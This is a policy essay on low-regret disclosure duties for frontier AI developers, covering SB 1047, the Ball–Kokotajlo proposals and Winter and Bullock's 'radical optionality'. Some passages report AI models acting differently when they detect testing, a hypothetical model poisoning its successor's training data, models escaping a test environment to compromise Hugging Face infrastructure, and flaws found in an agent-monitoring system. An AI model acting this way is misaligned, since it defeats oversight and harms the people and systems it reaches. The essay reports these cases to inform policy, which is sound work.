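# No-regrets transparency requirements for the largest AI developers

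## The information gap and the idea of a no-regrets duty

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People have argued for years about which rules these companies should follow, and much of the argument depends on questions nobody can settle yet, such as how fast the technology will advance and how much harm it could do. Some AI policy writers think the law should begin now by requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety plans, test results and serious incidents. They argue that almost any later policy would need this information and that the requirement costs little.

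If they are right, disclosure is a no-regrets policy, meaning one that proves worth having however the future turns out. A low-regret policy loses something in some futures, but little compared with what it saves in others. Which label fits a given duty, if either does, depends on what a developer must reveal and who gets to see it.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". A developer knows how it trained a model, how the model scored on tests for dangerous abilities, and which safeguards failed during development. Outsiders know what the developer chooses to publish and what they can learn by using the finished product.

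Test results are the most visible part of this, since developers usually publish some of them when they release a model. But even the developer's own knowledge is incomplete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests, so dangerous abilities can go undetected before release. Requiring developers to disclose what they have found cannot reveal what they missed.

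The gap is wider for models that the public has never used, because they have no customers to complain about them and no outside researchers to probe them. Developers use new models inside the company, often for AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. A model doing this work could poison its successor's training data or insert exploitable flaws into code if it had hidden faults or an intruder had tampered with it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists what governments and the public cannot reliably determine about internal use: which systems a company runs, what they can do, how staff use them, whether anyone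 follows the stated safety protocols, and what worrying behaviour occurs.

Most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from what companies choose to disclose. Charnock and colleagues collect several of Anthropic's disclosures about its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic said that its staff used the model widely in the later stages of its development, that they reported an average fourfold gain in productivity, and that it ran a 24-hour round of stress tests before wide internal use. These facts are useful, but another company could have kept all of them private. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on how far AI now automates AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

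Near misses are harder still to see. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. It excluded events that nearly caused harm and weaknesses caught before they could. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, therefore define incidents to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

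There is some evidence that outsiders find problems that insiders overlook. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This case involves one expert at one company that had let him in, so it suggests that access is worth having but offers little evidence about developers who refuse it. Rein also had direct access to the system, which a written disclosure would not have given him.

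### The usual duties

A *disclosure duty* is any legal duty to reveal information. A few kinds recur in proposals and laws for frontier AI.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, eight of which set out conditions for halting development. A model report, which companies often call a system card, describes a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer normally publishes it when the model is released, so it can leave out what the company does with its models between releases.

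A developer files an incident report to notify an authority of a critical safety incident, an event serious enough that the law requires the developer to report it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives the ordinary deadline as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Whistleblower protection forbids a developer to punish employees who take evidence of danger or lawbreaking to the authorities. It produces no documents, but it makes a false framework or a missing incident report riskier for the company, since someone on the staff will usually know.

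A transparency duty requires a developer to publish information, while a reporting duty requires it to inform a government body, which may keep what it learns confidential. California's law uses both, according to Kodama and Chen. Large developers publish their safety frameworks on their websites and report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company can also publish and report the same facts. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI informed both the public and the European Union's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

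Supporters of disclosure disagree about whether developers should publish information or report it confidentially. Publication lets any researcher or journalist check a claim, but it can expose trade secrets or show an attacker where safeguards are weak. Confidential reports avoid those risks but depend on the office that receives them. Kolt and colleagues want that office to have secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, which they admit governments would have to build up. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a general summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the sensitive detail. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks for regular, confidential federal visibility into the automation of AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, generally prefers publication.

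Both kinds of duty differ from a substantive rule, which governs what a developer may build or release, or which safeguards it must have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now asks for substantive rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. The distinction is slightly blurred in California, where a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The state lets the company choose its safeguards but holds it to the ones it wrote down, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to promise less.

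### Where "no-regrets" comes from

The phrase "no regrets" became common in the climate debates of the early 1990s, when governments disagreed over how much the planet would warm and how much to spend on preventing it. The 1995 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, used the phrase only for measures that would at least cover their cost to society through benefits other than slowing climate change, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air. A sceptic could therefore support such a measure without changing their view of climate change.

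Loft insulation is a simple example. Suppose it costs $1,000 and saves $1,200 in fuel. The owner gains $200 even if warming proves harmless, and if warming proves dangerous, the insulation has also cut emissions at no net cost. If it saves only $900, it is low-regret rather than no-regrets, because the owner loses $100 if warming proves harmless, but will have spent that $100 on a useful cut in emissions if warming proves dangerous.

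Decision theorists give regret an exact meaning. For an action *a* in a future *s*, where *V* is the value of the result:

regret(*a*, *s*) = (the highest *V* that any available action achieves in *s*) − *V*(*a*, *s*)

If warming proves harmless, doing nothing would have been best, so the $900 insulation has a regret of $100. Regret matters most under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on which model of the world to use. Averaging over the possible futures then means little, because nobody knows how to weight them. Analysts instead test policies against many futures and look for a policy whose regret stays small in all of them.

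Applying the idea to AI raises two complications. First, the everyday use of "no-regrets" compares a measure with doing nothing, whereas the formula compares it with the best thing anyone could have done. If dangerous models arrive soon, a government that had required only disclosure might regret it badly, because a substantive rule would have served it better. Second, insulation visibly lowers the owner's fuel bills, but the benefit of a disclosure duty is less clear if AI turns out to be harmless. Disclosure might produce good evidence that the risks are small, or prevent a panicked overreaction, but neither benefit is certain. "Low-regret" is therefore the safer description to start from.

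### Who makes the argument about AI

It is also the description that IFP chose. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, subtitle their report "23 low-regret policy recommendations". They wrote it after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research. The authors are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, and so they look for preparations that make sense either way. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their summary, lists five criteria. A measure should:

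- target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid putting the more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The cost criterion is close to the climate definition. The paper encourages companies to publish a good deal about the science of AI progress and about how much of their own research they have automated, but it recommends against requiring this by law. The legal mandates it proposes cover safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, repeated the "low-regret" label in his newsletter and added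 that the ideas would give governments more options later (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*).

Others had made much the same case. In October 2024, two writers who had disagreed over SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, proposed a joint programme in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* describes "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as good practice develops. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, lists "light-touch information-gathering authorities" first among steps that improve security without significantly hindering innovation. He and Christoph Winter call their wider strategy "radical optionality" because it keeps later choices open.

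"Lightweight" refers to a duty's burden and "optionality" to its later usefulness, so a duty could easily have one quality without the other. For example, a form that nobody ever reads is lightweight but has no later use.

There may also be fewer no-regrets policies than their advocates hope. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh considered AI policies under several scenarios, from an international slowdown to an open race between companies, and found only a few that he could endorse with confidence. Stronger security for data centres, for instance, has clear benefits but may also hide a secret burst of progress. Marsh does want the US government to know far more about AI development, but he proposes a joint committee of Congress with subpoena power rather than a standing duty on developers.

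Amodei now thinks that disclosure alone is no longer enough. He explains that Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 because the risks were still too vague for good substantive rules, a period that in his view is over. This shows that a measure that is useful and imposes little burden can still be insufficient, not that the earlier laws were a mistake.

### Three tests

The argument makes three separate claims. Each can serve as a test of a law or proposal, which may satisfy one and fail another.

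A requirement passes the use test if most later policies would need the information it produces. A licensing agency would need to know which tests detect dangerous abilities. A court hearing a damages claim would want a record of what the developer knew and which precautions it took. Officials who wanted to slow AI research would need to know how much of it AI already does, and a government inclined to leave the industry alone would want evidence that doing so is safe. Specific items can still fail the test. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report scores on two public benchmarks, but concede that the best models may soon reach the top of both, after which the scores would reveal little. They also concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the models behind it.

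The cost test is whether the burden is small for those who bear it. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to fall in the initial set-up and later reports to take little work for companies that already write system cards, but they did not measure this. Staff time is also only part of the burden. A public report that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. The public bears some of the burden too, because a developer that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. A libertarian would add that officials who gain the capacity to regulate may go on to use it needlessly, and Bullock grants that he cannot rule this out.

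The duty passes the neutrality test if legislators can adopt it without first settling the larger disputes about AI. One dispute is over how fast AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will have slowed, continued at its present rate or accelerated dramatically. Another is over how severe the harm will be, with informed opinion ranging from mostly harmless systems to human extinction.

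People also disagree about which policy to use. Licensing would require developers to get approval before they release a model; liability would let them release it but make them pay for any harm it caused; restraint would slow or stop the most dangerous work. A duty to publish a safety framework commits nobody to any of these, although people who favour restraint may fear that legislators will pass it and then do nothing more.

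In the United States, neutrality is hardest to keep on the question of whether Washington or the states should make the rules. A federal disclosure law can preempt, or override, state law. ARI proposes a federal floor. Complying with it would satisfy any state requirement that is no stricter, and states could go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026, would instead displace the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency sections, the state laws would remain displaced, with no federal duty in their place.

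## The 2024 proposal by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote their joint programme after the defeat of SB 1047. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, had criticised the bill. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, had supported it. If two people who disagreed about the bill wanted the same disclosure duties, those duties may be worth having whoever is right about AI. The strength of this inference depends on what the two men agreed to and what they left out.

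### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer would have had to publish the protocol, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The state's attorney general could have asked for the full text. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

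The bill combined these disclosure duties with substantive rules. It would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If a violation hurt someone or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

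Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than their risk. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

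Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill mostly told companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. This fairly describes the protocol but not the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Newsom's complaint about size applies to any disclosure duty with a compute threshold, and Ball later argued for regulating companies rather than models. But Newsom's demand for evidence is also a reason to require disclosure, since the developers hold much of it.

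### The four measures

Ball and Kokotajlo published their proposal in *Time* on 15 October 2024, about two weeks after the veto. They called transparency more likely than other regulation to win wide support and "lower-downside", which is close to calling it low-regret. Governments could require each measure by law, or companies could adopt it voluntarily.

They first proposed that the public should hear when a developer first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, even if the model is months from release. The developer's own safety plan would determine what counts as major. The developer would reveal only that it had reached the capability, and could keep the method secret. If the federal government's AI Safety Institute made the announcement, it could also leave out the developer's name. SB 1047 had nothing quite like this. It would have required developers to send the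 attorney general an assessment of a model's possible harms, but the deadline was 30 days after they first used the model for something other than training or testing, however early they had noticed the capability.

A supporter of SB 1047 could want the announcement as a warning, because a company might otherwise build a world-changing system largely in secret. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of a policy institute, similarly argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that early disclosure gives society more time to prepare. A sceptic of the bill could want the announcement to inform legislators, who might otherwise pass what Ball and Kokotajlo call "clueless laws". But the design has weaknesses. A developer with a vague safety plan would have little to announce. Omitting the company's name gives it little anonymity when only a handful of companies could have built the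 model, and news that something is possible may encourage rivals to try it.

Ball and Kokotajlo next proposed that companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic had already published a "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI a "model spec" for ChatGPT. Such a document shows how the company wants the model to behave, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous, without requiring the company to disclose its training data or methods. Users can then tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or deliberate, and researchers can collect and study the faults. Ball and Kokotajlo also thought that people have a democratic right to know which principles guide systems that may be used throughout the economy and government.

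A sceptic of regulation can fairly easily accept a requirement to publish a model's principles, because no official has to decide whether they are good. Someone who fears powerful AI gets a standard for checking the model's behaviour. A company would also take a greater risk by secretly training a model to favour its owners, since its published principles would then be false. However, a statement of intended behaviour is not evidence that the training worked.

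Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish safety cases. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. In its safety case, a company would explain how its models will pursue the intended goals, or at least why they will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive intellectual property from the public version. Outside scientists would read the safety case and point out mistakes, but nobody would have to approve it.

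A critic of SB 1047 could tolerate the measure because it has no approval step that an agency could use to delay a model. It also offers something to the bill's supporters, because a company would have to write down its argument, and experts might find flaws in it. But the company could release the model despite their criticism. It could also redact the test results on which its argument depends, and Ball and Kokotajlo did not say who would check the redactions.

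Ball and Kokotajlo proposed starting from the final text of SB 1047 for whistleblower protections. That text would have barred a developer from stopping or punishing an employee who took evidence of a violation, or of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and required the company to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Officials would have received the information first and could have published a complaint if that served the public interest, after removing confidential or dangerous details.

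Whistleblower protections place little burden on a company that has nothing to hide, which should appeal to sceptics, and they give supporters a way to catch companies that lie in their published documents. Copying the vetoed bill's text into a separate law would still have needed some care. The bill protected whistleblowers on two grounds, and one was a breach of its own safety duties, which never became law. A separate law would have to rely on the other ground, unreasonable risk, which is harder for an employee to judge.

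### Does agreement show merit?

Ball and Kokotajlo disagree less about AI itself than their dispute over the bill suggests. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. Ball also regards AI-assisted research on bioweapons as a real threat. His doubts are about government, which he told Wiblin is "sort of meant to be reactive" in a democracy. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether disclosure would appeal to people who expect AI to develop slowly.

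*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on that point. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think that humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Among their co-authors were Kokotajlo and two colleagues, who gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. Both groups nevertheless wanted developers to be required to disclose their safety measures. They also wanted detailed reports on why companies believe their systems are safe, stronger whistleblower protection, and for the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and the principles that companies try to instil in their models. These proposals include all four of the 2024 measures in some form.

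Another apparent convert, Gary Marcus, is less convincing. Transformer's article counts the cognitive scientist, whom it describes as typically sceptical of AI safety concerns, among the advocates of transparency. But in the testimony it quotes, he calls independent oversight "vital", and oversight can mean much more than disclosure.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had asked a Senate subcommittee for similar measures twelve days before the veto. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said that developers of high-stakes AI should disclose their training data, tests, risk management, internal deployments, safety cases and incidents. She argued that these disclosures would help whether AI advanced quickly or slowly, and would also help with present-day problems. A year later, in Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, she called AI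 policy "very fractured" but said many people could agree on greater visibility into the leading companies.

This kind of agreement is stronger evidence than the number of supporters alone, because Narayanan can judge whether disclosure would be useful if AI develops slowly, and Kokotajlo can judge whether it would be useful if AI develops fast. If each is right about the future he knows best, the measure is worth having in both. The supporters could still share a blind spot about cost, since nearly all of them study or write about AI for a living and would read the documents without having to pay to produce them. So their agreement is better evidence that disclosure is useful than that it is cheap.

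Supporters of disclosure may also want the same information for incompatible reasons. Toner asked for disclosure partly so that the government could "ramp up" its oversight as AI advanced, and in the same testimony she recommended licensed auditors and clearer liability. Ball hoped that better information would prevent bad laws. If developers reported a string of near misses and Congress responded with a licensing scheme, Toner might be pleased, but Ball might conclude that he had helped bring about something he opposed. If the reports gave little cause for alarm, people who wanted strict rules could find them harder to pass. Legislators would be better informed either way, so the requirement could still be worth having, but one side may regret supporting it.

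Ball and Kokotajlo also reached agreement by leaving things out. They did not say which companies their measures would cover, what the penalties would be, or whether Congress or the states should act, and they did not settle who, if anyone, may stop a dangerous release. Toner was similarly open about means in a 2025 interview, where she suggested that Congress could question executives at hearings, which requires no new disclosure law.

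Audits are an example of what can happen once legislators fill in such details. Early drafts of SB 53, California's later transparency law, and of New York's RAISE Act required independent audits. Ball recounts in his February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that legislators removed these requirements. He thought this was probably for the better, because the drafts did not settle who would do the audits or who would vet the auditors. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, by contrast, wanted auditors to evaluate models regularly, even during training.

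Ball has since moved towards them. In the same essay he compares the present laws to a rule that Walmart must publish its accounts but need not let anyone audit them. He expected that independent verification of developers' claims would be appropriate within a year or two, and preferred that private bodies do it under federal supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has many co-authors, including Ball and Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who worries a great deal about extreme risks.

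Verification would raise the cost of disclosure, perhaps modestly. Ball estimates that public companies pay, on average, less than 0.1 percent of their revenue for a financial audit, although he took the figure from an AI tool's analysis and a few searches. AI auditors also lack the settled standards that accountants use. Ball disclosed a financial interest in verification. He held a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, and insurers might require verification before providing cover.

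### What became of the measures and their authors

Whistleblower protection has made the most progress in law, since SB 53 includes it. Publishing a model's goals and principles has spread mainly as a voluntary practice, and the Institute for Progress was still proposing a legal mandate in 2026. Safety cases have become law only in a weaker form. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to document their assessments of catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and their measures against it. Ball points out that neither law provides a way to check in advance that companies follow their own plans.

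Early disclosure of capabilities has made the least progress. As Ball describes them, neither law requires a developer to tell the public when it first observes a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. Companies sometimes volunteer a warning. Transformer's article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI described their models as "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make bioweapons, and that Google expected Gemini might reach a critical level of hacking ability within months.

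The lack of a legal duty may matter more now than it did in 2024. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, summarizing the conversation in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, says that companies will increasingly make their most important decisions, about internal use and automated AI research, before any public release. Rules that take effect only on release would not cover those decisions.

Ball now works for OpenAI, one of the companies that disclosure laws cover. After a period as a White House adviser on AI, he joined the company in July 2026 to lead a team on frontier AI policy and internal governance, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he told readers of his newsletter that OpenAI would have no say over what he wrote there, but that he might be unable to discuss lawsuits or confidential plans. When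 he comments on disclosure now, he therefore has better access to the facts but is less free to share them.

In February Ball still opposed substantive safety standards because he doubted that officials could design good ones. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) accepts that a small class of serious risks needs collective action, which he wants to keep "as narrow and modest as possible". Concentration of power is one reason for disclosure that both men share. Ball considers it the largest risk in the long run, and Kokotajlo ranks it second, after loss of control over AI. In their 2024 article, they warned that a few companies and senior officials might be the only people who knew about the most capable systems.

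Kokotajlo has concluded that much stronger measures are needed. His group's scenario *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he named "total research transparency" as one of the deal's principles, so that AI projects would stop keeping their research secret. In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that such a law would matter but would not change the basic situation, because the companies would still be in a race.

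## Winter and Bullock's argument for keeping options open

Christoph Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, and his colleague Charlie Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments will have to make hard decisions about AI, that nobody can yet say which ones, and that preparing takes years. They therefore advise governments to avoid overregulating AI for now, and to spend the time gathering information, hiring experts and creating legal powers that they can adapt later. Winter and Bullock do not claim that a transparency law would end the race between AI companies. Ball and Kokotajlo had shown that people on opposite sides of a dispute could want the same disclosures, and Winter and Bullock try to explain why both sides should want them.

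Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, described the strategy as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating. That description is slightly generous, because Winter and Bullock do take a side on substantive rules, which they would mostly postpone.

### The four premises

Winter and Bullock start from "a real possibility" that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, by which they mean AI that sets off a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They leave the defence of this premise to others, but they warn that people tend to misjudge exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 percent a year. This shows that experts can miss a trend, but it is not evidence that the trend in AI will last. The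 premise is modest enough to need little evidence. In a shorter version of the argument from July 2026, Bullock extends the period to about 15 years and asks readers to grant only "a small chance".

Winter and Bullock also argue that nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do, how much good or harm it will cause, or which policies will suit it, so detailed rules written today could easily address the wrong problems. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Bad rules also tend to stay in force, because changing them is slow and expensive. But neither home taping nor the early internet threatened mass casualties, so a government could safely wait to regulate them.

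Uncertainty also makes disclosure requirements harder to design, because officials who cannot foresee the dangers cannot be sure which facts to ask for. Winter and Bullock's general remedy for outdated rules is to let an agency update the details. An agency could revise its disclosure questions in the same way, but companies would then not know in advance what they would have to answer.

Winter and Bullock's third premise is that a technology with major military uses will inevitably require some government oversight. They direct this at libertarians such as Adam Thierer, who favours "permissionless innovation". They concede that excessive regulation of nuclear power arguably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. But almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, Winter and Bullock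 expect governments to intervene whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government could do so harshly and badly. The comparison is persuasive only for AI that is as dangerous as a weapon. Libertarians can reject it if they expect AI to remain ordinary software rather than become transformative in this sense.

Finally, they argue that governments need years to build the capacity for good oversight. Officials must recruit scarce experts, arrange secure ways to test models and share information, and draft legal powers that are both flexible and lawful. AI companies can pay experts many times what governments can. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the British figure is far too low. If governments begin only once the risks are unmistakable, it may be too late for a measured response.

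### From the premises to disclosure

If governments will need to make decisions they cannot yet foresee, they need information useful for many different decisions and people who can interpret it. A disclosure duty helps provide both. By handling real reports, officials learn which test results matter and how to keep secrets safe. A report on a 2026 model may be useless by 2028, but the person who read it will be better at reading the next one. If collection began during a crisis, inexperienced staff would handle the companies' most sensitive information, which would be bad for the companies as well as the public.

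Winter and Bullock want both publication and confidential reporting, since each makes up for the other's weaknesses. An agency could leave much of the published material to academics, advocacy groups and independent researchers, who together have far more time and expertise than it does, and concentrate on the confidential reports. Winter and Bullock also argue that state laws should require publication and the federal government should collect the confidential reports, because most American states cannot process sensitive reports securely.

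Winter and Bullock would then add audits, which they admit are more burdensome, and federal protection for whistleblowers who reveal a serious danger even when nobody has broken the law. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning, so an employee who objected would have had no violation to report.

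Winter and Bullock test whether this would be useful under different policies by considering two writers with opposite hopes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over the development of the most powerful AI in a vast national project, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid such centralisation and favours technologies that strengthen defence. If Aschenbrenner is right, officials who already understand the technology will run the project better. To people who share Buterin's hopes, Winter and Bullock argue that a government with good options is less likely to seize control in a panic. This second argument is weaker, because a government that knows who holds each model and where the computers are could also seize them more easily.

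The strategy is "radical" in how much Winter and Bullock would let governments spend. They think a policy would be worth its cost to taxpayers even with a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, provided it had a 5 percent chance of making the transition to transformative AI go better. Taken alone, this reasoning would justify almost any expense, but they treat harm to innovation differently from public spending. They would not use the same reasoning to defend a ban on AI research, because slowing AI could also forfeit enormous benefits, such as help in preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war. Their case for disclosure therefore depends heavily on the claim that it barely hinders innovation.

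### What the option is worth

Option value is the value of being able to choose later with better information. Winter and Bullock do not calculate it for disclosure, but an example with invented numbers shows how their argument works and what could undermine it.

Suppose a disclosure duty uses 1 unit of society's resources in every future, including the time of company staff and officials. In some futures, the government later needs substantive rules, and having years of reports to draw on lets it write a rule worth 40 units instead of a hasty one worth 25, a gain of 15 units. In the other futures, the government never needs such rules and the reports are useless.

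| Invented example | Government never needs substantive rules | Government needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | −1 | +14 |
| No duty | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the government will need substantive rules, then:

expected net value = 15*p* − 1

This is positive when *p* is greater than 1/15, or about 7 percent. At 20 percent, the duty is worth 2 units on average. The duty is low-regret rather than strictly no-regrets because it loses 1 unit if the rules never prove necessary, while going without it loses 14 if they do. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that their policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI progress levels off well short of transformative systems.

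Their premises also suggest a minimum for *p*. If transformative AI would certainly require substantive rules, then *p* is at least as high as the chance of transformative AI. On these numbers, someone who put that chance at 10 percent should support the duty, even if they thought today's models were harmless. But if officials made good use of the reports only half the time, the average saving would fall to 7.5 units and the break-even chance would double to about 13 percent.

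More seriously, disclosure might delay a stronger rule, because legislators who have just passed a transparency law may feel that they have dealt with AI. Suppose this possibility reduces the expected value by 5 units. The expected net value is then 15*p* − 6, and the break-even chance rises to 6/15, or 40 percent.

An average loss of 5 is a harsh assumption, because a delay does harm only in futures where the government needed the stronger rule. At *p* = 40 percent, the loss in those futures would have to be 12.5 units, nearly as much as the 15 that disclosure saves. If the loss were only 5 units in those futures and zero in the others, the break-even chance would be just 10 percent. But a 1-in-4 chance of a delay that does 50 units of harm would also produce an expected loss of 12.5, and anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may think 50 is too low.

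Disclosure is therefore easiest to defend as an addition to whatever else a government would have done, because it then displaces no stronger rule and the break-even chance stays near 7 percent. The case is weakest when legislators pass a disclosure law instead of a stronger rule they could have passed.

Winter and Bullock tell people who want strict regulation to support disclosure while continuing to campaign for stricter rules. In doing so, they assume that disclosure would not displace those rules. They argue that the most ambitious proposals, such as a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on building data centres, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. If so, disclosure cannot be displacing them. This is plausible for a treaty, but less clearly true of intermediate measures such as the compulsory testing that Amodei now proposes.

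A supporter of compulsory testing could accept the disclosure duties but reject the advice to postpone other rules. Bullock acknowledges that such a supporter will think the strategy does not go far enough, but replies that it is still better than the status quo. That is true, but the status quo may not be the only alternative.

### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The calculation assumes that disclosure imposes little burden. Winter and Bullock's main example of a low-burden requirement is a federal rule that never took effect. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent one compulsory survey in January 2024 and in September proposed making the reporting regular.

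The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), covered people and organisations in the United States, and US citizens and companies abroad. They would have had to report if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring or building a very large cluster of computers for AI training, or if they planned to do either within six months. The bureau believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

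Every quarter, a covered company would have emailed the bureau about these activities and plans. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers. It would have had seven days to clarify an answer, although it could have asked for more time. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this by email for another seven quarters.

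The bureau's questions had to cover:

- the company's current and planned training of models, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

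The bureau could also ask about other subjects, since its questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Winter and Bullock want this kind of flexibility, but it also made the eventual burden hard to predict. The answers would have stayed confidential, because the Defense Production Act, which the bureau relied on, forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

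### One email or 5,000 hours

Winter and Bullock describe the total burden as about five companies each sending "one email" to the Bureau of Industry and Security every few months. Bullock had earlier called it "an e-mail or two" in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), though he also explained the follow-up questions. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), sounds more demanding, with "detailed reporting" on development, cybersecurity and red-teaming.

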